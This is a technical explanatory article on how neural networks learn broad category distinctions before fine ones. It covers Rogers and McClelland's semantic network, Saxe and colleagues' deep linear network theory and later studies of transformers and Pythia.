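The size of the initial weights is also doubtful. The draft describes them as small random values from a uniform distribution with a variance of 0.9. That distribution runs from −1.64 to 1.64, so the representation units could start anywhere between 0.16 and 0.84. Rogers and McClelland describe the early patterns as all very similar, which is hard to reconcile with such a wide range, so 0.9 may instead be half the width of the distribution. A replication would ideally test both readings, since large initial weights can change which representations a network learns.

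### Bars, trees and a map

Rogers and McClelland displayed the values of the eight representation units in three ways.

The simplest display is a row of eight bars for each item, one bar per unit. At epoch 50, the rows for all eight items looked much alike. At epoch 100, the animals' rows resembled one another and differed from the plants' rows. At epoch 150, the trees' rows differed from the flowers' rows, and even the rows for the rose and the daisy looked different.

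They then drew a cluster tree for each of these epochs. The procedure joins the two items whose representations are closest in Euclidean distance, treats the pair as a single item and repeats until everything is joined. The height of each join shows the distance between the two things it connects. At epoch 50, the tree was nearly flat and its groups were essentially random. At epoch 100, its two main branches separated the plants from the animals, but the oak was paired with the rose instead of the pine. At epoch 150, all the groups matched the taxonomy.

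The third display is the MDS plot, whose lines fork into two bundles and then four. It shows all eight items at ten equally spaced points in the first 1,500 epochs, all embedded together. By epoch 1,500, the network gave every correct property an activation above 0.6. The axes are labeled "first component" and "second component", which suggests classical MDS, but Rogers and McClelland don't name the version or report how well the two-dimensional plot fits the original distances.

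### Are ten points enough?

Ten equally spaced points in 1,500 epochs are 150 epochs apart, or about 167 if the first is at epoch 0, and none falls at epoch 50 or 100. According to the cluster trees, the network went from almost no structure to the complete hierarchy between epochs 50 and 150, so the map has at most one point from the period when the groups appeared.

The map probably shows two bundles before four because it is less sensitive to small differences in distance than a cluster tree. A cluster tree joins the oak to the pine as soon as the oak is slightly closer to the pine than to the rose. On the map, a reader sees trees and flowers separate only when the distance between them is large compared with the rest of the picture. If that distance was small at epoch 150 and kept growing, both displays are correct, but the map then shows how the groups moved apart after they had formed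 and is too coarse to show when they split.

The cluster trees have a weakness too, because random initial weights put small random distances between the items, and a real difference affects the tree only once it exceeds those distances. If all the real differences grew uniformly, the largest would pass that threshold first, so the tree for such a network could also separate plants from animals at epoch 100 while still pairing the oak with the rose.

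Better evidence comes from a graph of the average distances between plants and animals, between birds and fish, and between the robin and the canary over 2,500 epochs. Rogers and McClelland calculated these distances from all eight representation units, so projection to two dimensions can't have distorted them. The levels separated in fairly distinct stages, with the plant–animal split largely complete before the finer ones began. If the distances had grown uniformly, the three curves would have risen together in fixed proportion.

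### Why the lines branch

The animals share many properties, so the network makes similar errors on them and corrects their weights in similar directions. This explains why they end up near one another, but not why the canary separates from the salmon and the oak at different times, when each item could move straight to its final position. Rogers and McClelland's explanation has two parts.

One part concerns the weights from the representation units toward the properties. Suppose that all four animals still have the same representation, that one hidden unit has an activation of 0.5 for each of them, and that the network's output is 0.5 for both "move" and "fly". (This leaves out the second hidden layer, the plants and the effect of the S-shaped curve.) All four animals can move, so the error on "move" is +0.5 each time. With a learning rate of 0.1, training on each animal raises the weight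 from the hidden unit to "move" by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025, or 0.1 for all four.

The weight for "fly", however, has a total change of zero, because the robin and the canary each raise it by 0.025 and the salmon and the sunfish each lower it by the same amount. As long as birds and fish have the same representation, the network can't learn which of them fly.

The other part concerns the weights from the item units to the representation units. Errors on "fly" push the birds and the fish apart only weakly, because an error reaches the representation units only through the weights that connect them to the property. If the weight to "move" has grown to 0.5 while the weight to "fly" is still 0.01, an error of 0.5 on each gives a push of 0.25 from "move" and 0.005 from "fly", so the error on "fly" has a fiftieth of the effect on the canary's position.

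These two effects form a loop. At first, all eight items have nearly the same representation, and the errors on "move" mostly cancel, because half the items can move and half can't. But the errors push the animals' representations in a slightly different direction than the plants', and these differences add up over many epochs. Once the two groups differ a little, the weights to "move" and "roots" can start to grow. Larger weights carry stronger error signals back, which drive the groups further apart. The push from "move" fades when the network has learned which items can move, because no error is left to send back. Meanwhile, the weaker pushes from "fly" and "gills" have been adding up within the animal group, and the same loop starts among the animals.

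Rogers and McClelland checked this by measuring the error that reached the representation units when they presented the canary to the network. When the representations of plants and animals were beginning to separate, the error from properties that distinguish the two groups, such as "move", was much larger than the error from "fly" or "sing".

The plant–animal split comes first because an animal and a plant differ on 15 to 18 properties in total, while a bird and a fish differ on 10 to 13. The animal–plant total includes properties such as wings and gills, which only some animals have. Counting only the properties that separate every member of one group from every member of the other would suggest a different order, since five separate animals from plants ("animal", "move", "skin", "plant" and "roots") and eight separate birds from fish.

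All eight items share properties such as "grow", unlike "fly". The network learns these shared properties fastest because training on one item never undoes what it learned about them from another, but they move every representation in almost the same direction and so don't separate the items. Such shared movement can dominate an axis of a joint embedding. It doesn't seem to have done so here, because the lines start in the middle of the map and spread outward.

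### Why the canary has wings before it is yellow

The network learned that the canary has wings before it learned that the canary is yellow, even though three of the eight items are yellow (the canary, the daisy and the sunfish) and only two have wings (the robin and the canary). It learned "yellow" at about the same time as "sing", which is true only of the canary. The order of learning therefore did not depend only on how common each property was.

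Rogers and McClelland call the deciding factor *coherent covariation*, meaning that whole sets of properties occur together across items. Wings, for example, occur with feathers, flying and the name "bird". These properties all push the network's representations of the robin and the canary in the same direction, so what it learns about one bird also helps with the other. Yellow things have little else in common. The robin is the item most similar to the canary, but it is red, so until their representations have separated, learning that the canary is yellow increases the network's error on the robin.

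The difference shows up in the covariance of two properties. This is the share of items that have both properties, minus the product of the shares that have each one. "Move" and "skin" belong to the same four of the eight items, so their covariance is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. For "wings" and "feathers" it is 0.19, and for "yellow" and "wings" it is only 0.03. "Grow" has a covariance of 0 with every property because it doesn't vary across items.

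Pairs of properties that vary together are only part of the explanation, because a pair unconnected to other properties has little influence on the network. Rogers and McClelland therefore calculated the eigenvectors of the whole covariance table, which pick out larger patterns in order of strength. The strongest pattern contrasts plants with animals, the second birds with fish, the third trees with flowers, and the fourth red with yellow. The weaker patterns are contrasts between single items. According to Rogers and McClelland, frequency has a small effect, changing how strongly the network activates a property compared with others at the same level but not when the network learns it.

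### What the researchers built in

Rogers and McClelland gave the network a finished list of properties, such as having wings or gills, taken from a taxonomy, so the hierarchy it learned was one that people had already put into the data. The simulation adds the order in which the network learned the levels of that hierarchy. The data are also unusually tidy. There are only eight items, every group has exactly two members, and there are few exceptions besides the pine, which has no leaves.

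The one-unit-per-item input is a simplification too, because each unit stands for a whole kind of thing, whereas a child sees particular cats and has to work out that they belong together. To test whether this mattered, Rogers and McClelland trained a larger network with separate input units for five cats and five dogs. The cats had identical properties, and the network gave them nearly identical representations. The dogs' properties differed slightly, and their representations were further apart, except for Lassie and Laddie, whose properties were the same. The network thus grouped the animals even though the input didn't indicate which were cats, but it still relied on hand-written properties.

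Jain, Lake and Gureckis (2020), in *Extending the Rogers and McClelland Model of Semantic Cognition (2003)*, tried to remove this dependence by training a network directly on image pixels. They reported that it reproduced several of the original model's predictions. However, their conference report is a one-page abstract that has no figures and doesn't list the predictions, so it doesn't count as a replication of the branching plot. Using pixels also changes the problem, because pictures of a robin and a canary may already resemble each other before training, whereas the original network's inputs were all equally different.

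The infant brain scans by O'Doherty and colleagues don't support a general rule that broad categories come first either, because both levels of category were already present at two months. But Rogers and McClelland did not propose such a rule. They expected toys and tools, for example, to separate late because the members of each group have so little in common.

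## Why do broad distinctions separate before fine ones?

Rogers and McClelland's loop explains why the lines branch, but not when each split happens or which data would change the order. Saxe and colleagues made the problem solvable by removing the S-shaped curve from every unit. The simplified network only multiplies and adds, but it still learns in stages. Its equations give the distance between any two hidden representations at any moment of training.

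### The learning equations

Let x be the input list for an item, W₁ the table of weights from the input layer to the hidden layer, and W₂ the table of weights from the hidden layer to the properties. The hidden representation is then W₁x, and the predicted properties are W₂W₁x. A network of this kind is a *deep linear network*. If the learning rate λ is small, the weights hardly move during one epoch, and the corrections from all P training examples add up to:

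τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σ − W₂W₁)

τ dW₂/dt = (Σ − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ

Time t is measured in epochs, and τ = 1/(Pλ) is the time constant of learning. Σ is the table of input–output correlations. When each item has its own input unit, Σ is the table of items and their properties, up to a constant factor. The expression in brackets is the remaining error. Each equation multiplies this error by the weights of the other layer, so if the weights of both layers start near zero, both change slowly at first.

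These equations assume that the inputs for different items are uncorrelated and equally strong. Giving each item its own input unit satisfies this, but so does any set of perpendicular input patterns of equal strength.

### Splitting the data into modes

To solve the equations, Saxe and colleagues use a *singular value decomposition*, which rewrites a table as a sum of simpler ones:

Σ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

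Each term is a *mode*. It links a list v, with one number per item, to a list u, with one number per property. The *singular value* s is the strength of the link.

The MDS example used a table of four items and seven properties ("grow" for all the items, "move" for the animals, "roots" for the plants, and one property for each single item). Without the constant factor, its modes are:

| Mode | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose | Singular value |
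|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | √7 ≈ 2.65 |
| Animals–plants | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | √3 ≈ 1.73 |
| Canary–salmon | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Oak–rose | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1 |

Centering the table removes the first mode. The last three modes are the contrasts that classical MDS finds in the same table, and the MDS eigenvalues are the squares of their singular values: 3, 1 and 1.

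As in the Rumelhart network, properties that only some of the animals or plants have also count toward the animal–plant contrast. "Move" and "roots" each add 1 to the contrast's squared singular value, and the four individual properties add 0.25 each, for a total of 3. The canary–salmon mode gets only 0.5 each from "fly" and "swim", for a total of 1.

### How a mode grows

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, in *Supplementary Information*, follow each mode separately. Let c be the mode's strength in the first layer of weights and d its strength in the second, so that the whole network carries it with strength a = cd. The learning equations become τ dc/dt = d(s − a) and τ dd/dt = c(s − a). If c and d start out equal, they stay equal, and:

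τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

The solution, for a starting strength a₀, is:

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

This is an S-shaped curve. The mode grows slowly at first because a is small, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining error, s − a, becomes small. The factor a is the mathematical form of Rogers and McClelland's loop, in which the more of a distinction the network has learned, the faster it learns the rest.

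While a mode is weak, it grows exponentially at a rate that depends on its singular value s. With τ = 1, the animal–plant mode grows about 32-fold per unit of time and the canary–salmon mode about 7-fold. A modest difference in singular values therefore becomes a large difference in strength. A mode that starts at a small value ε takes about (τ/s) ln(s/ε) to come within ε of its final strength, so its learning time is roughly inversely proportional to s.

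Saxe and colleagues (2013) also give the time a mode takes to reach half its final strength, (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1). If every mode in the example starts at 0.001, the time is 1.49 for the shared mode, 2.15 for the animal–plant mode and 3.45 for the two single-item modes.

### The four items over time

The two layers contribute equally to a mode of strength a, so each has strength √a. An item's position along that mode in the hidden layer is therefore √a·v, where v is the item's number in that mode. The hidden units may mix these coordinates by a rotation, which doesn't change the distances between items.

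The canary and the salmon differ only along the canary–salmon mode, so the squared distance between them is twice that mode's strength. The squared distance between the canary and the oak is the strength of the animal–plant mode plus the strength of one single-item mode.

| Time | Animal–plant mode | Single-item modes | Canary–salmon distance | Canary–oak distance | Ratio of distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
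| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.007 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.83 | 2.6 |
| 2.5 | 1.33 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 1.21 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 1.64 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 1.39 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 0.75 | 1.22 | 1.57 | 1.3 |
| End | 1.73 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.65 | 1.2 |

The ratio rises and then falls, as expected under progressive differentiation. It peaks at about 2.6 near time 2.1, so the hierarchy is most visible midway through training. At that point, the animal–plant axis accounts for 86% of the variance between the items, compared with 46% at the end. A researcher who mapped only the finished network would see four fairly evenly spaced points and could easily miss the hierarchy.

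The hierarchy is stronger in the network's predictions than in its hidden layer, with final distances of 1.41 and 2.00. A prediction contains each mode at full strength, while the hidden layer contains it at only the square root of that strength. Saxe and colleagues point out that semantic distinctions should therefore be sharper in behavior than in neural activity. They cite some evidence for this but note that nobody has tested the exact relation in detail.

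Learning in stages also produces temporary mistakes. The correct value of "fly" for the salmon is 0, but the network's prediction rises to about 0.38 near time 2.6 before falling back. The shared mode and the animal–plant mode each eventually add 0.25, because the salmon resembles the canary in both. The canary–salmon mode, which eventually subtracts 0.5, develops later. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to children's false beliefs, for example that worms have bones. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) uses the same equations to show that a training example's influence on the network's predictions changes as the network learns the hierarchy.

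### A network without a hidden layer

If the inputs connect directly to the properties, there is only one table of weights, and the strength b of a mode follows:

b(t) = s(1 − e^(−t/τ)) + b₀e^(−t/τ)

The singular value of a mode sets its final strength but has almost no effect on how long the mode takes to reach it. Starting from zero, all modes grow uniformly. Each reaches half its final strength at time 0.69, and the canary–oak distance between predictions is always 1.41 times the canary–salmon distance.

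The difference also appears in the time each mode needs to come within 0.001 of its final strength, starting from 0.001:

| Mode | With a hidden layer | Without a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by all | 2.98 | 7.88 |
| Animals–plants | 4.31 | 7.46 |
| Canary–salmon, oak–rose | 6.91 | 6.91 |

A hidden layer doesn't let a linear network compute anything new, because a single table of weights equal to W₂W₁ would give the same outputs. It affects only how the network learns to produce them. Adding more hidden layers changes learning less than adding the first. Saxe and colleagues found the same S-shaped growth in deeper linear networks, and the MDS maps of four successive hidden layers looked similar. These networks don't represent broad categories in one layer and fine ones in another.

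### Why a hierarchy has this order of singular values

Because a result for one hand-made table might not hold for other hierarchies, Saxe and colleagues generated data from a branching process similar to evolution. Each property starts at the top of a tree as +1 or −1, with equal probability. The value passes down every branch to the items at the tips, with a small probability of changing sign on each branch. When this is repeated for many properties, items with a recent common ancestor have similar lists of properties.

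Suppose the tree has four items and the probability of a change is 0.1. If similarity is the average product of two items' property values, it is 0.64 between the two animals and 0.41 between an animal and a plant. To get the squared singular value of a distinction (apart from a constant factor), we add up one item's similarity to all members of its own group, including itself, and subtract its similarity to all members of the neighboring group:

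- Animals–plants: 1 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.41 = 0.82
- Canary–salmon: 1 − 0.64 = 0.36

The value for the broad distinction is 0.46 higher than the value for the fine one. This difference is the number of animals (2) times how much more similar they are to each other than to the plants (0.64 − 0.41 = 0.23). The same holds at every level of a larger regular tree. As long as items with a more recent common ancestor are more similar, the difference is positive and the broader distinction has the larger singular value.

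Saxe and colleagues put these singular values into the formula for a(t) and made an MDS map of the resulting hidden representations. The map has the same sequence of forks as Rogers and McClelland's plot. In 2013, they also trained ten networks from different random weights on data from a three-level tree with 10,000 properties, and the growth of the modes closely matched the theory.

They call progressive differentiation an "inevitable consequence" of deep learning on hierarchical data. This is true for the network and data in their proof but not in general, because the similarities between items and how the network is trained can both change the order in which distinctions separate.

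### When the middle level comes first

The strongest distinction in a hierarchy can be at a middle level. The table gives invented similarities for eight items, divided into animals (birds and fish) and plants (trees and flowers). The two cases differ only in the similarity between items from different subgroups of the same group, such as a bird and a fish.

| | Ordinary hierarchy | Strong middle level |
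|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two birds | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Similarity of a bird and a fish | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| Similarity of an animal and a plant | 0 | 0 |
| Squared singular value, animals–plants | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Squared singular value, birds–fish | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Squared singular value, canary–robin | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In the second case, birds tend to lack the properties that fish have, and vice versa. This makes animals less similar as a group and strengthens the contrast between birds and fish, so the network separates birds from fish before it separates animals from plants. The items still form a tree, but a bird is less similar to a fish than to a plant, which the branching process doesn't allow.

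Saxe and colleagues suggest that this could explain the basic-level advantage in psychology, where people learn and use names such as "bird" more readily than "animal" or "robin". They add that the advantage need not conflict with broad-to-fine development in infants, because studies of it usually involve naming by older children or adults.

The categories can also depend on a single property. If we add "brightly colored" to the table of seven properties and assign it to the canary and the rose, the animal–plant mode stays the same, but the canary–salmon and oak–rose modes disappear. One of their replacements, with a singular value of 1.36, groups the canary with the rose and the salmon with the oak. Although the salmon's properties haven't changed, the network now learns to group it with the oak before it learns everything that separates it from the canary.

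### Rings and crossed categories

The theory also applies to data without a hierarchy, and Saxe and colleagues made MDS maps of training for several kinds of structure. One is a ring of 20 items, each most similar to its neighbors. The modes of a ring are waves, and the longest waves have the largest singular values. The network therefore learns broad differences in position before fine ones, even though the data contain no groups.

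The two longest waves have the same singular value and grow together. After we subtract any movement shared by all the items, these waves place the items on an expanding circle. On a flat map, the items' lines spread outward without forking. Coarse-to-fine learning can therefore occur without branching. The finer waves are then in dimensions that the map leaves out.

Another of their examples has four pairs of items arranged in a tree, and the same distinction, such as male versus female, divides every pair. Up to a constant factor, the singular values are 2.97 for the top split, 2.2 for the splits below it and 2 for the distinction within pairs. In the hidden layer, the two items in each pair separate last, at the same time and in the same direction in all four pairs. The network has learned one distinction within the pairs, although a reader who assumes a tree would count four.

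### How small a category can be

Real categories may be small groups among many unrelated items and properties. Saxe and colleagues worked out when a linear network can detect such a group. Suppose a category has Kₒ of the Nₒ items and K_f of the N_f properties. A category property occurs in a member with probability p, and every other combination of item and property occurs with the lower probability q. They define the *coherence* of the category as:

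C = (p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) × KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f)

If C is 1 or less, none of the network's modes reflects the category, at least in the limit of very large tables. The network can still learn the individual items, but no direction in its hidden layer corresponds to the category.

Saxe and colleagues give an example with 1,000 items and 1,600 properties. If p is 0.4 and q is 0.1, the first factor is 1, and a category of 40 items and 40 properties has a coherence of 1,600/1,265, or about 1.26. They say that the network can learn this category easily, but by their formula the correlation between the items' positions on the learned mode and their true membership would be only about 0.48. A category of 60 items and 60 properties would reach 0.83, while one of 30 and 30 would fall below the threshold. The threshold is low, but a category just above it would look blurred on a map.

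### What the starting weights change

The stages depend on small starting weights. The formula for a(t) shows this for the four items:

| Starting strength a₀ | Animal–plant mode at half strength | Single-item modes at half strength | Highest ratio of canary–oak to canary–salmon distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 4.15 | 6.91 | 10.5 |
| 0.001 | 2.15 | 3.45 | 2.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 1.10 | 1.3 |

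All three networks end with the same ratio, 1.17. Smaller starting weights lengthen the wait before each mode rises but hardly affect the rise itself, so the stages become more distinct. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) gives a theorem for the limit of very small weights. In units of log(1/ρ), where ρ is the starting size of the weights, a mode rises at time 1/(2s). Between two such times, the network's predictions contain the modes it has already learned in full and essentially nothing of the others.

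The formula also assumes that the two layers start balanced (c = d) and that the modes don't interfere with each other. Small random weights approximately meet these conditions, because each layer grows fastest along the strongest modes, which aligns the weights with those modes while the predictions are still close to zero. It is less clear what happens when the conditions aren't met. The survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) lists as an open question whether a network still learns modes in sequence whenever they all interact.

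In *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge* (2022), Braun, Dominé and colleagues solved the equations for many other starting weights. They trained networks on eight living things organized in a hierarchy. The error fell slowly and in steps from small random weights, but quickly and smoothly from large ones. The networks that started with large weights learned to predict correctly, but the similarities between their final hidden representations didn't match the hierarchy.

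Large initial weights don't always have this effect on the final representation. When Braun and colleagues used large weights that were balanced between the layers, the error again fell quickly and smoothly, but the hidden representations ended up with the same similarities as in the network that started with small weights. In their MDS maps of the networks' outputs, the paths from large weights look chaotic but end in the same arrangement as the paths from small weights. A hierarchy on the final map is therefore no evidence that the network learned it in stages.

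*From Lazy to Rich* (2024) concludes that the relative scale of the two layers' starting weights determines whether the hidden representations come to reflect the task ("rich" learning) or stay close to their random starting point ("lazy" learning). *Get rich quick* (2024) finds that unequal starting scales can lead to rich learning quickly. So neither learning speed nor overall weight size is enough to predict what the maps will look like.

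### Inputs, noise and the optimizer

Real inputs are usually correlated. Saxe and colleagues solved a special case in which the inputs vary along the same contrasts as the modes. The time to learn a mode is then roughly proportional to 1/(sv), where v is the variance of the inputs along that mode's contrast. In their example, a network has to report the difference between a rectangle's width and height. The more closely width and height are correlated, the less their difference varies and the longer the network takes to learn it. A network could therefore learn a fine distinction before a broad one if the inputs vary much more along the fine one.

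The equations also average over all the examples, whereas most networks train on a few at a time, which adds noise. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, found that this noise doesn't fundamentally change the sequence. The noise along a mode is greatest before the network has fully learned that mode. In their experiments, the results held at least qualitatively even when the weights were neither balanced nor lined up with the modes.

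The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, matters much more. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with spectral gradient descent, a simplified relative of the Muon optimizer. Under spectral gradient descent, all unfinished modes grow at the same rate, so the weakest modes reach their final strength first.

For the four items, this would remove the broad-to-fine order. If the layers stay balanced, the canary would be equally far from the salmon and the oak until both distances reached 1.41, and then its distance from the oak would grow to 1.65. The data and the network would be the same as before, so hierarchical data alone don't guarantee progressive differentiation.

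### From linear to nonlinear networks

Saxe and colleagues' formula doesn't apply to most networks in use, because they are nonlinear. Many researchers instead study a more general pattern called *saddle-to-saddle learning*. A saddle is a setting of the weights at which the error is flat, so learning nearly stops, although the error still decreases in some direction. In the linear network, each saddle corresponds to having learned some modes and none of the rest. Training slows near one saddle, leaves it when the next mode has grown large enough, and approaches another.

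Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) extended this idea to several kinds of nonlinear networks in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. They proved that any setting at which a small network stops learning also exists inside a larger network of the same kind, and that the larger network behaves like a smaller one along certain paths. Training can then work like adding one effective unit at a time. The unit may be a hidden unit, an image filter or an attention head (a component that combines information from different parts of the input), depending on the network.

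A linear network learns one more mode with each additional effective unit, so it learns the strongest distinctions first. It learns modes with equal singular values together, and if all the singular values are equal, the only plateau is the initial one. Zhang and colleagues also found learning in stages when the starting weights were large, provided that those weights contained only a few independent patterns.

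In a simplified attention network, however, the stages come from differences in the heads' starting weights. The head that happens to have the largest starting weights grows much faster than the others, so plateaus appear even if the relevant singular values are equal. Adding heads shortens the plateaus because the largest starting weights are then closer together. Learning in steps therefore doesn't imply that each step corresponds to a level in the data.

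*Focus and Dilution* (2026) analyzes the stages of attention training one saddle at a time, and *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) follows the smallest nonlinear case in detail. A ReLU unit passes on positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. Starting from small weights, the two units first turn toward the same direction, then grow together until they near a saddle. This resembles two items, such as a canary and a salmon, sharing a path before a fork, except that the lines would trace hidden units instead of items.

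Zhang and colleagues' analysis of the learning process covers only networks with one hidden layer, and part of it is heuristic. They offer simulations and a conjecture for deeper networks. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) addresses how long a deep network takes to leave its first saddle. It also lists earlier reports of stepwise error curves in large image networks. Those curves are consistent with saddle-to-saddle learning, but we can't tell from a drop in error which items have separated.

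The linear theory reproduces and convincingly explains the forks in Rogers and McClelland's plot, but nobody has derived them from the equations of the original network. That network's units use a logistic curve, which is a shifted and rescaled tanh. Zhang and colleagues found that networks with tanh units, which have an S-shaped response, begin like linear networks but probably don't follow the saddle-to-saddle pattern in general.

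van Rossem and Saxe (2024), in *When Representations Align*, came closer to a nonlinear theory of the distances themselves. They assumed that a network is flexible enough to act like an arbitrary smooth function and derived three equations for the distance between two items' hidden representations, the difference between their predictions, and how well that difference matches the correct one. After fitting two constants, the equations closely matched networks with 20 layers and various response curves. They also matched reasonably well when van Rossem and Saxe tracked two handwritten digits while a network trained on a large set of digit images.

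As in the linear theory, the distance between the two items stays almost constant at first if the starting weights are small, and this plateau disappears if they are larger. With small starting weights, the squared final distance is proportional to the distance between the inputs times the distance between the correct outputs. But the equations describe only two items at a time, and a hierarchy requires at least three.

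## Does the same order appear in vision and language networks?

Saxe and colleagues' theory covers small linear networks that learn from tables of items and their properties. A language model is a large nonlinear network that learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in text, without being given such a table. Researchers have still looked for broad-to-fine learning in language models, usually by studying predictions or weights rather than MDS maps of hidden representations.

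### An artificial language with three levels

The correct hierarchy is hard to define for real text. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) avoided this problem in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models* by inventing a language. Each sentence has one token from each of four categories, in the order M, N, P, Q, and each category has 40 tokens. N, P and Q are each split into halves, and a sentence that takes its N token from the first half must also take its P and Q tokens from the first halves. P and Q are further split into quarters of 10 tokens, and each quarter of P occurs with only one quarter of Q. A filler token at the beginning or end of the sentence keeps the network from relying on fixed positions. The tokens have no meaning, so two tokens are alike only if they occur with the same other tokens.

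The network was a very small transformer, the type of network used in current language models. It had one layer and one attention head, and it represented each token as a list of four numbers, called an embedding. The embedding serves the same purpose as the eight representation units in the Rumelhart network, because at the start of training only the random weights make some tokens more similar than others.

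Wang and colleagues saved the network every 1,000 steps for 150,000 steps and mapped the 80 P and Q tokens at all these checkpoints together. The map is a joint embedding, but it was made with an autoencoder instead of MDS. The autoencoder is a second network that compresses each list of four numbers to two, which are the map coordinates, and is trained to reconstruct the original four from them. It minimizes the reconstruction error and is not designed to preserve distances, so a wide gap on the map may be a narrow one in the network. By step 24,000, the P tokens had separated from the Q tokens, with no visible groups inside either. The halves were separate by step 69,000 and the quarters by step 134,000.

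The map shows a single network. To find out whether the order was typical, Wang and colleagues trained 100 more from different random weights and examined their predictions instead of mapping them. They gave each network the start of a sentence it had never seen, up to the P token, and added up the probability it assigned to each of three sets: all 40 Q tokens, the 20 in the correct half, and the 10 in the correct quarter. On average, the total for all Q tokens approached 1 first, followed by the total for the half and then the total for the quarter.

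Part of this result is guaranteed because the quarter lies inside the half and the half lies inside Q, so their total probabilities can't come in any other order. Suppose a network's predictions moved in a straight line from equal probabilities for all 170 tokens to the correct probabilities. Halfway there, the network would assign a probability of about 62% to Q, 56% to the correct half and 53% to the correct quarter. Q would cross any threshold first, even though the network had learned all three levels at the same rate.

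One network's token rankings are more convincing evidence. At step 15,000, the 40 tokens it ranked most likely to follow a P token from the first quarter were all Q tokens, but the four quarters of Q were mixed together. Some tokens that never follow such a P token in training ranked above some that do. A network moving in a straight line would always rank the correct tokens above the rest. This one had learned that a Q token comes next but applied the rule too widely, much as the linear network briefly predicts that a salmon can fly.

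Halves probably came before quarters because of the N token, which indicates which half of Q will follow but not which quarter. The P token indicates the quarter, and therefore also the half, so the network gets two clues about the half and only one about the quarter. The M token indicates only that a Q token will come. The hierarchy in the category names doesn't by itself explain the order. The table linking P tokens to Q tokens consists of four equal blocks, and its singular values are the same for the contrast between halves and the contrasts between quarters, so by the linear theory the network would learn them together from P alone. The explanation based on N also predicts the same result for any order of M, N and P, as long as Q comes after all three. The result held in all six possible orders, with ten networks for each.

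### Animals and plants in next-word prediction

The linear theory can apply to text only if there is a table whose modes the network learns. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, propose one with a row for each word and a column for each context, the text that comes before the word. An entry is 1 if the word follows that context anywhere in the training data and 0 otherwise. They subtract each column's mean and split the table into modes.

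They then assume that the network is flexible enough to give every context any hidden representation it needs. If training also minimizes the squared error, the learning equations are the ones Saxe and colleagues solved, and a mode's learning time is inversely proportional to its singular value. Language models normally minimize cross-entropy instead, which depends on the probability the model gives the correct token. With cross-entropy the modes interact, and Zhao and Thrampoulidis have no exact solution. In their simulations, the strongest modes still started growing first.

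They also trained a two-layer transformer on sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". The strongest mode of this dataset separates plants from animals, and the next mainly separates mammals from other animals. For each context, they checked which set of words the network predicted. By epoch 20, the network distinguished contexts that fit any animal from contexts that fit any plant. It learned narrower sets, such as the organisms that live in water or reproduce with pollen, between epochs 40 and 200.

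This is the same order that Rogers and McClelland found, but here the network is a transformer trained on sentences, which still come from a hand-made table of properties. The published comparison covers only epochs 0, 20, 40 and 200. The paper's maps are PCA projections of the embeddings after training, so they can't show the order in which the groups formed.

Modes are harder to interpret in ordinary text. Zhao and Thrampoulidis took 10,000 contexts and a vocabulary of 1,000 words from each of two collections, one of simple stories and one of Wikipedia articles. Most individual modes had no nameable meaning. Recognizable groups, such as past-tense verbs, months and proper names, appeared only when they combined five to seven of the strongest modes and grouped words with the same pattern of plus and minus signs. A network could therefore learn its modes strictly in order of strength and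 still produce a first split that nobody can label. A map with two axes would show only two of those five to seven modes.

The theory also assumes at least as many hidden dimensions as words. Language models in use have far fewer, so they can't represent every mode in full. Zhao and Thrampoulidis suspect that such models keep the strongest modes, and a small simulation with squared error supports this.

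### Word categories in Pythia

He and colleagues dated the reorganization of the readout in Pythia, a language model trained on ordinary text, and also asked when the readout's rows began to reflect the meanings of words. They tested this with simple classifiers rather than a map, using 35 categories from WordNet, a dictionary database that sorts words into classes such as nouns for animals. For each category and checkpoint, they trained a classifier to pick out the category's tokens from the rest of the vocabulary, using only the rows of the readout.

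He and colleagues scored the classifier by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of category members it accepts and the share of other tokens it rejects. Guessing gives 0.5. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, the median score rose from 0.499 before training to 0.874 at the end. They counted a category as decodable once its score stayed above a threshold of at least 0.55 for three checkpoints in a row. All 35 categories became decodable between steps 128 and 1,000, within the first 1% of training, and 19 of them did so at step 256.

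Some of this could come from spelling variants, because "dog" might be in a classifier's training set and "Dog" in its test set. When He and colleagues kept such variants in the same set, 34 categories still became decodable by step 1,000, while the one other category, nouns for relations, never rose above chance. The scores were also higher than those for random sets of tokens with similar frequency, length and spelling. Pythia's rows therefore seem to pick up word meaning very early.

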